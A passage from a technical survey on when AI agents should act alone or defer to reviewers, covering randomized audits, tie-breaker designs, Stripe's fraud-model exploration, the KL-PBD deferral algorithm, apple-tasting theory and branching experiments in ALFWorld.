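A verdict can also be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the problem. An audit that counts "approved afterwards" as success would have counted this defective work as successful.

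### How many cases to randomize

If reviewers refuse a share s of the deferred requests, and the shop executes m of the refused proposals at random and finds a success rate of p, the 95% interval for the gain extends

1.96 · s · √( p(1 − p) / m )

on either side. In the example, this is 1.96 × 0.4 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40) = 0.054. For two separate random groups, as with the damaged goods, it is 1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ), where p₁ and p₀ are the two success rates and n₁ and n₀ the group sizes. Halving the interval takes four times as many cases, and if the sample does harm, four times as much harm.

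| Refused proposals executed | 95% interval for the gain | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ± 11 points | 6 or 7 |
| 40 | ± 5.4 points | 26 |
| 160 | ± 2.7 points | 104 |
| 640 | ± 1.3 points | 416 |

Making a decision often takes fewer cases than making a precise estimate. Deferring these requests is worthwhile if the gain is above 5 points, which requires that fewer than 77.5% of the refused proposals would have ended well. Suppose only 3 of the first 10 do. If the true rate were 77.5%, the chance of so few successes would be about 0.2%, so the shop could stop there, after about 6 extra failures. However, a shop that checks after every result and stops when the answer looks clear can't use an ordinary confidence interval, which assumes a fixed sample size. Choe and colleagues describe confidence sequences, which are wider but remain valid however often the shop checks the results.

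### Sampling most where the rule is undecided

Randomizing cases near the deferral threshold is useful because the result can change what the shop does with such cases. A wrong assignment also does little harm there, since the two choices are about equally good.

Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, work out this tradeoff for loyalty programs and scholarships. In a tie-breaker design, everyone with a high score gets the treatment, nobody with a low score does, and a coin toss decides for those in between. In their basic model, half of the cases get the treatment, and its benefit changes in a straight line with the score. If the middle share Δ of cases is random, each case is worth

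1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as much information as under a sharp threshold. Randomizing everyone gives a factor of 4, and randomizing the middle half gives 2.3. The short-term loss in this model grows with Δ², so randomizing the middle half costs only a quarter as much as randomizing everyone.

More randomization always adds precision here, so the only reason to keep the band narrow is what randomizing more cases would cost the shop. The symmetric band also suits a treatment that half of the cases receive, but the refund agent defers only a fifth. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) shows that other designs can do better when the share treated is not half. There is always an optimal design with just two treatment probabilities, a lower one for every case below some score and a higher one for every case above it. For the shop, this might mean reviewing 5% of low-scoring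 requests and 90% of high-scoring ones.

A band around the threshold also leaves out low-scoring requests, so the shop needs to sample those separately to find the agent's confident mistakes.

### Stripe's fraud models

In his 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat described a system deployed at the payments company Stripe that randomizes in this way. Stripe's model scores each card payment for fraud, and the company can block payments with high scores. In Manapat's example, a model retrained a year after the first one went live does much worse, because it can't learn from the payments the first one blocked.

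Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Each of these gets a weight of 20 in training and evaluation, and every payment below the threshold gets a weight of 1. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 out of a million payments score above the threshold. Of these, 5,000 go through, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent, so the model would have stopped about 4,000 × 20 = 80,000 fraudulent payments. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below the threshold, so the model catches 80,000 / 90,000 = 89% of all fraud.

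The second version lets through a larger share of payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and a smaller share as the score rises, down to perhaps 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 at the maximum score. Each payment's weight is again 1 divided by its probability of being let through. Manapat compares this to a budget, in which a risk team might deliberately accept $10,000 of fraud a month and should spend most of it on payments the model is unsure about. For each payment, Stripe logs the score, the probability of letting it through, the decision the model would have made and the action taken. Stripe can then test any number of new models or thresholds on these records, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions that are running.

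Manapat also notes that a fraudster whose card fails will try again, so payments aren't independent, and the random choice has to cover a whole checkout session. Another difficulty was that when Stripe tracked its models over a rolling 90-day window, the estimates jumped when payments with weights as high as 10,000 entered or left the window.

The talk gives the design but no measured results. The random loans that Monedo made in Spain better show what such data costs. Its 1,967 random approvals led to about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal approvals would have. The loans were small, which limits the damage, and Kozodoi and colleagues know of only a few earlier lending studies with similar data.

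### Randomizing every action in a run

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) separately randomizes each of the many chances to review an agent's work during a long task. In a simulated shop, a customer-service agent proposes tool calls, such as looking up an order or canceling it. Before each call, a coin toss determines whether the call runs directly or another language model, GPT-6 Luna, reviews it first. The reviewer can approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information.

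The effect of reviewing a kind of call is then the difference in final success between runs where the coin came up "review" at that kind of call and runs where it didn't, with later calls still random. Estimating it requires only the known probabilities. With GPT-5 nano as the agent, reviews clearly helped with order cancellations and item changes, but the result for payment changes was inconclusive. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read-only calls made almost no difference on average, although reviewing lookups of account details helped.

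Estimating the value of a complete review policy is harder, because few randomized runs will match it at every step by chance. Sawarni and colleagues therefore assume that the effect of each review follows a formula based on a few features of the run so far. They used the same 2,280 randomized runs to evaluate nine policies, each of which reviews every call of one type, then checked the estimates with 456 new runs per policy. By both estimates, all nine policies were better than never reviewing. For eight of the nine, the estimate from the new runs fell within the interval from the randomized runs.

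The effect of review is still hard to estimate for rarely used tools. In a second environment, a simulated phone, reviewing calls that build a timestamp raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). For a tool that converts seconds to a time, which the agent seldom used, the interval ran from substantial harm to substantial benefit. Sawarni and colleagues looked at 49 groups of calls without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so two or three intervals could exclude zero by chance. They recommend confirming promising results in a separate trial.

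The reviewer was a model, which does not get fatigued, but human testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew. An organization with human reviewers should therefore randomize far fewer than half of the calls.

### Correcting a large log with a small random sample

The random sample is small because it is expensive, while the log is large but confounded. Combining them can give a more precise estimate than using the sample alone. Suppose each refund request is either a first claim or a repeat claim. In the log, 95% of approved first claims and 65% of approved repeat claims ended well. The 800 refused proposals include 400 of each, so a model trained on the approved ones predicts that 80% of the refused ones would have ended well. In fact, only 40% of the refused first claims and 10% of the refused repeat claims would have, or 25% overall.

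Now suppose the random sample of 40 happens to contain 30 first claims and only 10 repeat claims, and 13 of the 40 end well. The raw estimate is 32.5%, which is too high because the sample has too many first claims. The model's average prediction for the same 40 proposals is 87.5%, which is 55 points above the actual rate. Subtracting 55 points from its average prediction for all 800 gives 80 − 55 = 25%, the correct answer.

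The model's predictions were far too high, but they still corrected for the unlucky draw because the predicted difference between the two kinds of claim was right. In this example, though, the interval for the gain shrinks only from 5.4 points to about 5.0, since most of the noise comes from individual outcomes.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study the same combination for choosing between language models. Users often pick a model for reasons that also affect how they rate it. A reader who likes short summaries may choose a model known for brevity and then rate it highly. The method has three sources: a large log of such ratings, a small experiment in which chance picks the model, and the ability to rerun any model on a stored input. With x for the input, m for an output and a for a model, they prove that

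average score of model a on input x = E[ r(x, m) ], with m drawn from reruns of model a on x,

where r(x, m) is the average score that the experiment gives to output m on input x. The log doesn't appear in the formula. The experiment and the reruns identify the answer, and the log can only reduce the error.

The tests used 48 news articles and 20 summarization systems. A language model graded the summaries, and four simulated types of user gave different weights to qualities such as clarity and conciseness. The table shows the typical error in a system's estimated average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 20,000 logged ratings.

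| Randomized ratings | Log alone | Log, corrected by the experiment | Experiment alone | Features learned from the log, scores from the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.109 | 0.023 |
| 200 | 0.048 | 0.041 | 0.081 | 0.019 |
| 800 | 0.048 | 0.031 | 0.060 | 0.019 |

With 800 randomized ratings, the corrected log was more accurate than either the log or the experiment alone. Using the log only to learn which features of a summary matter worked even better.

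The methods ranked differently when the task was to pick the best system for each article. With 2,000 logged and 20 randomized ratings, a method that pools both sources had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone and 0.0330 for the method that learned features from the log. With 200 randomized ratings, the experiment alone had a regret of 0.0121, slightly better than pooling. These gaps are close to the noise. The experiment-only method ignores the log, yet its regret with 20 randomized ratings fell from 0.0170 to 0.0140 when the log grew to 20,000. The log alone matched pooling at 0.0128, so confounding did little to worsen this choice.

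The pattern was clearer in simulations, where the correct answer was known. With 20,000 logged ratings and 20 randomized ones, pooling the two had the lowest regret at all six strengths of confounding, but with 100 randomized ratings, using the experiment alone had the lowest regret at five of the six. The log is therefore most useful when randomized outcomes are very scarce.

Jin and Syrgkanis built both the logs and the experiments by resampling stored outputs. Their proof also covers only single answers. In a conversation, a refund agent's later messages depend on what the customer writes, which in turn depends on things about the customer that the log may not contain.

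### Reviewers who decline

So far, everyone has followed the random choice. Suppose instead that reviewers veto 10 of the 40 refused proposals drawn for execution, and 10 of the other 30 end well. If reviewers vetoed the worst ones, the 33% success rate is too high for the full 40. Worst-case bounds put the rate for all 40 between 25% and 50%, so the gain from deferring lies between 16 and 26 points before sampling error. The shop would learn more if reviewers marked unacceptable proposals before the draw. The estimate would then be sound for the rest, and only the marked ones would need worst-case bounds.

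Declined requests also waste time. *SEL-BALD* (Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) simulated insurance investigators who can decline to investigate a claim. Examining a request uses 1 unit of the budget whether or not the investigator accepts it, and an investigation uses another 5. When claims were chosen at random, 91% of the budget went to examining requests, and the resulting fraud model was right 78% of the time. When the claims that would teach the model most were chosen instead, it was right only 55% of the time, because this method kept selecting claims that the investigators always declined.

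One fix is to multiply the value of each label by the estimated probability that the investigator will accept the request. This reached only 76%, because early estimates of the investigators' behavior were poor and the method never tested them. The best version reached 99%. It also gathered information about what investigators accept, and used optimistic estimates for uncertain cases.

These accuracies exclude claims that investigators would never accept. The selected claims are also no longer a simple random sample, so they are better suited to training than to estimating an average. To estimate one, an evaluator would need to know each claim's probability of being selected and of being accepted.

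### Dangerous actions and rare failures

Some actions should never be executed at random, such as a command that might delete the customer database. The shop can limit random execution to actions it can reverse or compensate for, such as refunds under $100. But then it learns nothing about larger refunds unless it assumes their outcomes are similar.

Small samples also miss rare disasters. Suppose 1 in 2,000 refused proposals would expose another customer's data, and the shop considers this as bad as 500 ordinary failures. This risk adds the equivalent of 0.25 ordinary failures, on average, to each refused proposal that is executed, yet a sample of 40 has only a 2% chance of containing even one such case. If the shop executes m randomly chosen refused proposals and sees no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/m, which is 7.5% for a sample of 40. Showing that the rate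 is below 1 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 executions without a disaster, and the shop has only 800 refused proposals.

Ordinary internal traffic at OpenAI also contained too few rare, possibly dangerous situations to test the safety of an automatic reviewer for its coding agent's actions. OpenAI therefore used existing and synthetic test cases to test safety, and used the real traffic to measure how often the reviewer approved actions that users had approved.

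## Learning during deployment when only one choice reveals the truth

A fixed random audit costs the same every month, however much the shop already knows. The shop could instead update its deferral rule after every result and explore less as evidence builds up. This approach, called online learning, is difficult here because the rule determines what feedback the shop can learn from, and in many applications only one of the two choices produces any.

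### Feedback from acting and feedback from deferring

With selective labels such as loan repayments, only acting reveals the truth, so a lender explores by making some loans that look slightly unprofitable.

When a language model answers questions and an expert reviews some of the answers, the system instead finds out whether the model was right by deferring to the expert. If it releases an answer without review, a mistake may go unnoticed. Exploring then means deferring some answers that look good enough to release.

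Which errors persist also depends on which choice reveals the outcome. A lender that is too pessimistic about a group of customers never finds out, because it doesn't lend to them, but if it is too optimistic, defaults soon correct the error. With expert review, optimistic errors persist instead, because the agent learns the right answer only when it defers.

An agent that takes actions can be in either position. The refund agent's log records how every executed request ended, so acting reveals more about the agent than deferring does. A coding agent that introduces a security flaw is closer to the second case, because probably only a review would find the flaw.

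### How a learner gets stuck

Suppose a company's language model answers customers' questions. A review costs 1 unit, a wrong answer costs 5, and reviewers are always right. Releasing an answer without review costs 5 × (1 − accuracy) on average, so the company should defer to a reviewer whenever the model's accuracy is below 80%. On one kind of question the model is right only 60% of the time, but the company doesn't know this.

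The rule reviews the first three answers and from then on compares the average accuracy so far with 80%. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. In that case the average is 100%, so the rule accepts every later answer of this kind and gets no more labels. Each of those answers costs 2 units on average instead of 1.

If one of the three is wrong, the reviews continue, but a lucky run can still lift the average to 80%. Counting such runs, the rule gets stuck about 41% of the time. The opposite mistake is temporary because the rule keeps deferring and collecting labels. If a model that is right 95% of the time fails its first review, the new labels raise its average.

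Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, saw the same failure in simulations of a rule that trusts the raw average. In 100 runs on one set of math questions, the rule deferred 15% to 31% of the questions. Its loss exceeded the best policy's by 11 to 10,658 units, and the excess tended to be larger in runs with fewer reviews.

### How KL-PBD decides when to defer

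KL-PBD, the algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, replaces the raw average with a deliberately low estimate:

1. The language model answers each question 20 times. The system takes the most common answer, and the share of answers that agree with it sets the confidence level. With an extra level for questions without a usable answer, there are 21 levels.
2. For each level, the system counts the completed reviews and the share in which the model was right.
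3. It calculates the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given those reviews.
4. It defers if this lower bound is below the deferral threshold, and otherwise releases the answer.

Other confidence signals would work too. The algorithm doesn't assume that answers with 80% agreement are right 80% of the time.

Let n be the number of completed reviews at one level, p̂ the share in which the model was right, and T the number of questions the system will handle. The lower bound is the smallest q, up to p̂, for which

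n · [ p̂ · log(p̂ / q) + (1 − p̂) · log((1 − p̂) / (1 − q)) ] ≤ log T + log log T.

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a true accuracy of q would fit the observed share. As n grows, fewer low values of q satisfy the condition, so the bound rises toward p̂. Before the first review, the bound is 0.

The deferral threshold is 1 − M / c, where c is the cost of an error and M is the full cost of one more review. If an expert is always available, M is the cost of the review alone, and the threshold in the example is 1 − 1/5 = 80%. If cases are waiting, M also includes the cost of the delay that another case would cause, so the threshold falls as the queue grows. A deferred case counts toward n only after the expert has reviewed it.

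For a horizon of T = 10,000 and no queue, the right-hand side is 9.21 + 2.22 = 11.43. If the model has passed every review so far, the condition reduces to n · log(1/q) ≤ 11.43, and the lower bound is e^(−11.43/n). This bound first reaches 80% at n = 52, so the system needs 52 straight correct reviews before it accepts an answer. A model that is right 60% of the time would pass 52 straight reviews with a probability of about 3 in a trillion.

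This caution uses up reviews on questions the model answers well enough. The table assumes throughout that the observed share equals the true accuracy.

| Accuracy at this level | Reviews before the first acceptance | Cost of the unneeded reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52 | 52 |
| 90% | 312 | 156 |
| 85% | About 1,360 | About 340 |
| 81% | More than 10,000 | Up to 500 |

The last column subtracts the cost of the errors that the reviews prevent. At 90% accuracy, a review costs 1 and prevents errors worth 0.5, so it wastes 0.5. At 81%, the algorithm never accepts within the horizon, but each review wastes only 0.05.

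### Regret guarantees

Saketos and colleagues measure regret as the extra cost compared with a policy that knows the accuracy of every confidence level from the start. If there are K levels and each one's accuracy is at least γ away from the deferral threshold, the regret is at most of order

K · log(T) / γ.

The table shows that halving γ, the distance to the threshold, from 10 points to 5 roughly doubles the regret. If the accuracies can be arbitrarily close to the threshold, the limit on regret is of order √(K · T), apart from logarithmic factors. Increasing T from 10,000 questions to 100,000 raises log T by a quarter and √T by a factor of 3.2, so in both cases the regret per question shrinks toward zero. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve much on these rates in general.

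The comparison policy uses the same confidence levels as the learner. If one level mixes easy questions with a few that the model nearly always gets wrong, the best policy for that level treats them all alike, and the regret doesn't include the resulting errors.

### Results on GSM8K, NuminaMath and MedMCQA

Saketos and colleagues tested KL-PBD on GSM8K (school math problems), NuminaMath (harder math) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). They drew 100,000 questions per run from each dataset and used the dataset's correct answers as the experts' verdicts. An error counted as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.25, and the experts could complete about one review for every three questions. The table shows the average regret over 100 runs for two small language models.

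| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Raw average | Agreement taken as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

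KL-PBD+, a variant that accepts answers on less evidence, had the lowest regret in all six tests. Its regret was equivalent to at most 159 wrong answers over 100,000 questions.

The method in the last column never learns and treats 80% agreement as 80% accuracy. This worked well on some of the math questions, where it beat KL-PBD in two of the six tests. On MedMCQA, agreement was a poor predictor of accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

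The regret of a method that never learns grows in proportion to the number of questions, so KL-PBD should eventually overtake it. In the two tests that KL-PBD lost, it was still behind after 200,000 questions. A company with few questions and a well-calibrated score may therefore gain little from KL-PBD, though KL-PBD+ was ahead in both tests.

A better model also slows learning, because the system reviews fewer of the model's answers. Halfway through a run on GSM8K, KL-PBD had collected 2,649 labels for the larger model and 9,901 for the smaller one.

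### Apple tasting

The theory of one-sided feedback is much older than language models. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) describes a learner that must either taste or discard each apple it gets. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it.

The apple-tasting setting covers both directions of feedback. For a lender, tasting means making a loan, and a good apple is a customer who repays. For the company with expert reviewers, tasting means reviewing, and a good apple is a wrong answer that the review catches.

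Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the original guarantee. It starts from an ordinary learner that sees every label, tastes at most M₊ rotten apples and discards at most M₋ good ones. A simple conversion turns this into a learner that sees only the labels of tasted apples and makes at most

M₊ + 2√(T · M₋)

mistakes on average. The second term is the price of exploration. Suppose the learner tastes a random share p of the apples it would otherwise discard. This adds up to p · T rotten apples. The learner also discards about 1/p good apples before it notices each of the M₋ errors, for a total of M₋ / p. Setting p = √(M₋ / T) makes the two costs equal. With 10,000 apples and M₋ = 4, the learner should taste 2% of the apples it would discard, and the two costs are 200 mistakes each.

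The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the apples, as long as at least one rule the learner considers classifies every apple correctly. Raman and colleagues extended the theory to noisy labels, where regret relative to the best rule grows roughly as √T.

They also show that the difficulty depends on which outcome is rare. Suppose a learner faces infinitely many varieties of apple. If all but one are good, it can taste everything and make only one mistake. If only one is good, it has to keep tasting bad apples to find it, and the number of mistakes grows as √T. With full feedback, it would make only one mistake in either case. Looking for the one kind of question that a model gets wrong corresponds to the harder case, where only one variety is good.

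KL-PBD doesn't randomize, and it doesn't need to when questions arrive at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that a learner that doesn't randomize can make many more mistakes when an adversary chooses the questions. On hard problems where the best rule makes k mistakes over T questions, a randomized learner makes on the order of k + √T mistakes and a deterministic one √(k · T), ignoring logarithms. With k = 100 and T = 10,000, that is 200 mistakes for the randomized learner and 1,000 for the deterministic one, before constants. If fraudsters probe a refund agent for its limits, that is a reason to keep some reviews random.

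### Abstaining to get the label

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a classifier that receives the true label only when it abstains. One of its examples is a small device that can send difficult queries to a more accurate model in the cloud. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) covers the opposite case, where the classifier receives the label only when it predicts. This suits a system that gives the user no answer when it abstains, since nobody then works out the right one.

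Gangrade and colleagues' algorithm starts with N candidate classifiers, which may abstain on some cases, and discards any that a revealed label shows to have made a mistake. If the remaining candidates agree on a case, the algorithm does what they do. If they disagree, it abstains with probability p to get the label, and otherwise uses one of the candidates' predictions.

The algorithm makes at most about N / p mistakes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, and about p · T more abstentions than the best candidate that never makes a mistake. Lowering p reduces abstentions, but bad candidates take longer to eliminate. For any algorithm whose mistakes grow as T^μ, the extra abstentions must grow at least as fast as T^(1−μ).

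With 25 candidates, 10,000 cases and p = 5%, both numbers come to about 500. But with the constants and logarithms included, the theorem's 95% limit on mistakes is about 31,000, more than the number of cases. The theorem therefore describes how mistakes grow over long periods, but a company can't use it to predict its own mistakes.

The comparison with an error-free classifier also suits agents poorly. If every kind of case has some chance of error, the only error-free candidate may be the one that always abstains, which would make the limit on extra abstentions meaningless.

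A follow-up, *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025), allows errors up to a chosen rate. In its setting, a hospital can either test a patient or predict from symptoms whether the patient is sick. The algorithm, SCOUT, fits a risk model to the test results and tests everyone whose predicted risk is too close to 50%. The band around 50% starts wide and narrows as the model improves. With high probability, the share of wrong predictions stays below the chosen rate at all times, and the number of extra tests, compared with a rule that knows the true risks, grows only as √T.

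In simulations, SCOUT's error rate started far below the limit and rose toward it without exceeding it. But the limit applies to all patients, including those whose tests rule out a mistake. If the hospital tests 80% of patients, a 5% limit allows wrong predictions for up to 25% of the untested patients. A company that adopts such a limit for an agent should also check the agent's error rate on the cases it handles alone.

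In all these methods, the action for a case that the agent keeps is already decided. A content moderation system also has to learn whether to keep or remove the posts that no human reviews. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, show that the usual remedy, an optimistic estimate of how much a review would help, can then fail because it counts only the benefit for the post being reviewed. If the reviewers are busy, the system may skip the review, even though the reviewer's label would show how to handle every similar post. Their algorithm sends some posts to review just for the label, but allows only one such post in the queue at a time.

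### Learning from loans

In lending, a learner gets stuck by refusing too many loans. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a new bank that needs at least 70% of its loans to be repaid. The bank starts with a fixed cutoff on credit scores, then trains a model on the repayments it sees. When the first cutoff was 650 or higher, the trained model's decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. With a more lenient first cutoff, they could be close to optimal.

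Retraining doesn't necessarily help. Some learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on its training data. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that if such a method starts with a lending cutoff that is too strict and makes no errors on the loans it grants, the cutoff never becomes lenient enough.

Their remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of a loan and to reweight the results. In one version, as in Stripe's system, that chance shrinks as applicants get further onto the wrong side of the cutoff. With unlimited such data, a learner can find the best policy, provided no hidden confounder influenced the decisions.

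They also tested this on records of criminal offenders in Florida, where the decision was whether to release someone. A fixed cutoff did slightly better at first. After 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring policies were ahead, even counting what they had lost while exploring. However, the test treated the records as complete, although earlier decisions had probably determined some of the labels.

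The guarantee doesn't cover losses during learning. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) includes those losses but simplifies the problem to a single group of identical-looking applicants. The best policy is then more lenient at first than it would be if the lender knew the success rate.

For example, suppose that a loan pays off if the chance of repayment is above 80%, and that a new group repays either always or half of the time, with equal probability. The group's expected repayment rate is 75%, so the first loan loses 0.05 on average. If the first borrower repays, which has a 75% chance, the expected rate rises to 83.3% and each later loan gains 0.033 on average. The first loan therefore gains at least 0.75 × 0.033 = 0.025 for every later applicant, so two later applicants are enough to recover its expected loss.

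Wei also finds that a lender that values future profits less than present ones should stop lending to the group for good after enough early defaults, even though the group might still be profitable. A lender that cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future should always keep some chance of lending, because the cost of learning disappears in the average. An organization that will replace its agent's model within a few months is closer to the lender that values future profits less.

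### Assumptions that agents strain

KL-PBD's guarantees assume that the mix of questions and the model's accuracy at each level stay the same. Suppose the company from the earlier example updates its model, and accuracy at a level the rule already accepts drops from 95% to 60%. Answers at that level aren't reviewed, so the drop goes undetected. Over the next 10,000 answers, the errors cost 20,000 units, whereas reviewing everything would have cost 10,000. A random audit of 1% of those answers would have found about 40 errors in 100 answers. The company should also reset the review counts whenever it changes the model. Baharav and colleagues leave changing conditions to future work.

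KL-PBD also assumes that the answers it releases don't affect later questions, but each step an agent takes can change the situation it faces next.

Reviewers make two kinds of mistake, which affect KL-PBD differently. One is approving wrong answers, which makes the model look more accurate than it is but also makes their reviews less valuable. KL-PBD still compares the cost of a review with the errors these reviewers catch, so it correctly chooses whether to use them. However, the company doesn't see how many errors get through.

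Reviewers who replace right answers with wrong ones do more damage. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, and reviewers catch every error but also change a fifth of the right answers to wrong ones. The model's measured accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%, so the rule defers every time. Each review has an expected loss of 1 unit plus 0.19 × 5 = 0.95 from new errors, compared with 0.25 for releasing the answer. More reviews reduce the uncertainty around the 76% estimate but don't correct it.

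The guarantees also require a known, fixed cost for each error. Like the small random samples, 52 reviews can easily include no rare disasters, and if one appeared, KL-PBD would count it as an ordinary error. The company could set the cost of every error to that of a disaster, say 10,000 units. The threshold would then be 99.99%, and the agent would have to be correct in about 114,000 reviews in a row before it could act alone, which is more than eleven times the horizon.

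## Replaying or simulating the option that was not taken

Even a learner that explores sees only one outcome per case. A company can't both pay a refund and withhold it, for example. But many agents work inside software, where a developer can save the state of a task and continue from it more than once. A coding agent's workspace is mostly files, so a developer can copy them, let the agent continue in one copy, and have someone else take over in the other. This method, called branching, produces an outcome for both acting and deferring on the same case.

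### How branching works

Zhang and colleagues used branching to train controllers for agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Let the agent attempt a task and record every action.
2. Choose a point in the run and replay the recorded actions up to it. Discard the replay if it differs from the original at any step.
3. Execute each available choice from that point. In one branch the agent continues alone, and in another an expert takes over.
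4. Finish every branch and score the result. Quitting, the third choice, always scores zero.
5. Train a model to predict the scores from what was visible at that point.
6. In deployment, use the predictions to choose once, without executing any trial branches.

The second step replays recorded actions because a restarted language model may act differently, as Gonuguntla's coding agents did. A saved copy has to include everything that affects the task, such as the files, the database and the conversation so far. Restoring it can't undo an email that the agent has already sent.

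In ALFWorld, a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, minus 0.01 for each further step and 0.05 for a handover. Suppose the agent would fail after 15 more steps, while an expert would finish the task in 8. Continuing would score −1 − 0.15 = −1.15 and handing over would score 1 − 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.87, so the agent should hand over.

### Why a calibrated failure score still merges different cases

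Suppose an agent faces two equally common situations and would certainly fail in both if it continued. In the first, the expert can still rescue the task, so handing over scores 0.87. In the second, the agent has done something irreversible, so the expert would fail too, and handing over scores −1.20. Quitting scores zero in both. A controller that can distinguish the situations hands over in the first and quits in the second, for an average of 0.435. A controller that uses only the agent's risk of failure has to treat both alike. Handing over would average −0.165, so it should always quit, which scores 0.435 less per case on average.

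Zhang and colleagues found this mixture in their data. Among decision points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was the best choice at 46% and quitting was the best choice at 48%. The two kinds of decision point were interleaved when ordered by score.

Calibration changes the scale of a score without separating such cases, so any threshold on the new scale corresponds to one on the old scale. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, cut the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret of the resulting threshold rule stayed at 0.318.

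### Training on the value of handing over

A failure score could also do badly because its model is weak or its threshold is poorly chosen. To rule out these causes, Zhang and colleagues changed only what the model learned to predict and kept the 26 input features, the learning method and the threshold search the same. Regret here is the score of the best branch minus the score of the chosen one.

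| What the model learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, points spread over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Score of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Score of handing over minus score of continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Score of handing over | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both scores, predicted separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

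Using the score of handing over instead of failure cut regret from 0.51 to 0.09, a reduction of 0.42 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.50).

The fourth row is the gain from deferring, which is enough to choose between acting and deferring. It did worse than the expert's score alone because these controllers could also quit. A gain of zero can mean that the agent and the expert would both succeed or that both would fail, and quitting is right only when both would fail.

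These labels depend on the expert that takes over, which here was a planner built into the simulation. When the planner took random actions up to 40% of the time, training on its results still beat training on failure. When it took only two or three steps and then stopped, training on the score of handing over did worse than training on failure, and only the model that predicted both scores still beat training on failure.

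### The online test

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the planner with GPT-5.4, trained new controllers on branches that used it, and ran them on 300 new tasks.

| Rule | Tasks handed over | Tasks solved | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over or quit | 0% | 24% | −0.72 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | −0.39 |
| Decide by the failure score | 48% | 37% | −0.15 |
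| Controller trained on branches | 35% | 45% | 0.02 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | −0.01 |

The trained controller solved more tasks with fewer handovers than the failure score did, and its average score was higher in all six groups of runs. It also beat always handing over by 5 percentage points, but with 300 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

Because a failure subtracts as much from the score as a success adds, the controller scored only 0.03 more on average than a rule that gives up immediately (last row). Zhang and colleagues can't say how much of the controller's advantage over the failure score came from better handovers and how much from better decisions about when to quit.

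### Where a failure score is nearly good enough

The improvement was much smaller on two reasoning benchmarks, where intervening meant asking the same model to check its answer. On GSM8K, regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it fell from 0.436 to 0.417, and the interval for that reduction included zero.

A controller can add little if the intervention rarely helps or if the failure score already separates the cases well. To find out which applied, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's second attempt with the correct answer and retrained the controllers. The improvement on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the weak intervention had limited the gain there. On HotpotQA, the improvement rose only from 0.043 to 0.052.

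When an intervention always succeeds, knowing the true probability of failure without it is enough to decide whether to intervene. In this test, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one scored −0.5, and intervening subtracted 0.1 from the score. Continuing with failure probability p therefore scores 1 − 1.5p on average, while intervening scores 0.9, so the best rule is to intervene when p is above about 7%. The remaining improvement in this test came from estimating the risk better.

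A plain threshold has also worked well in ALFWorld. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) has a smaller model pass individual steps to a larger one when it is highly uncertain about its next action. Qwen3-80B solved 68% of tasks alone and 81% with help from GPT-5.2, which handled only about 15% of the steps. GPT-5.2 alone solved 78%.

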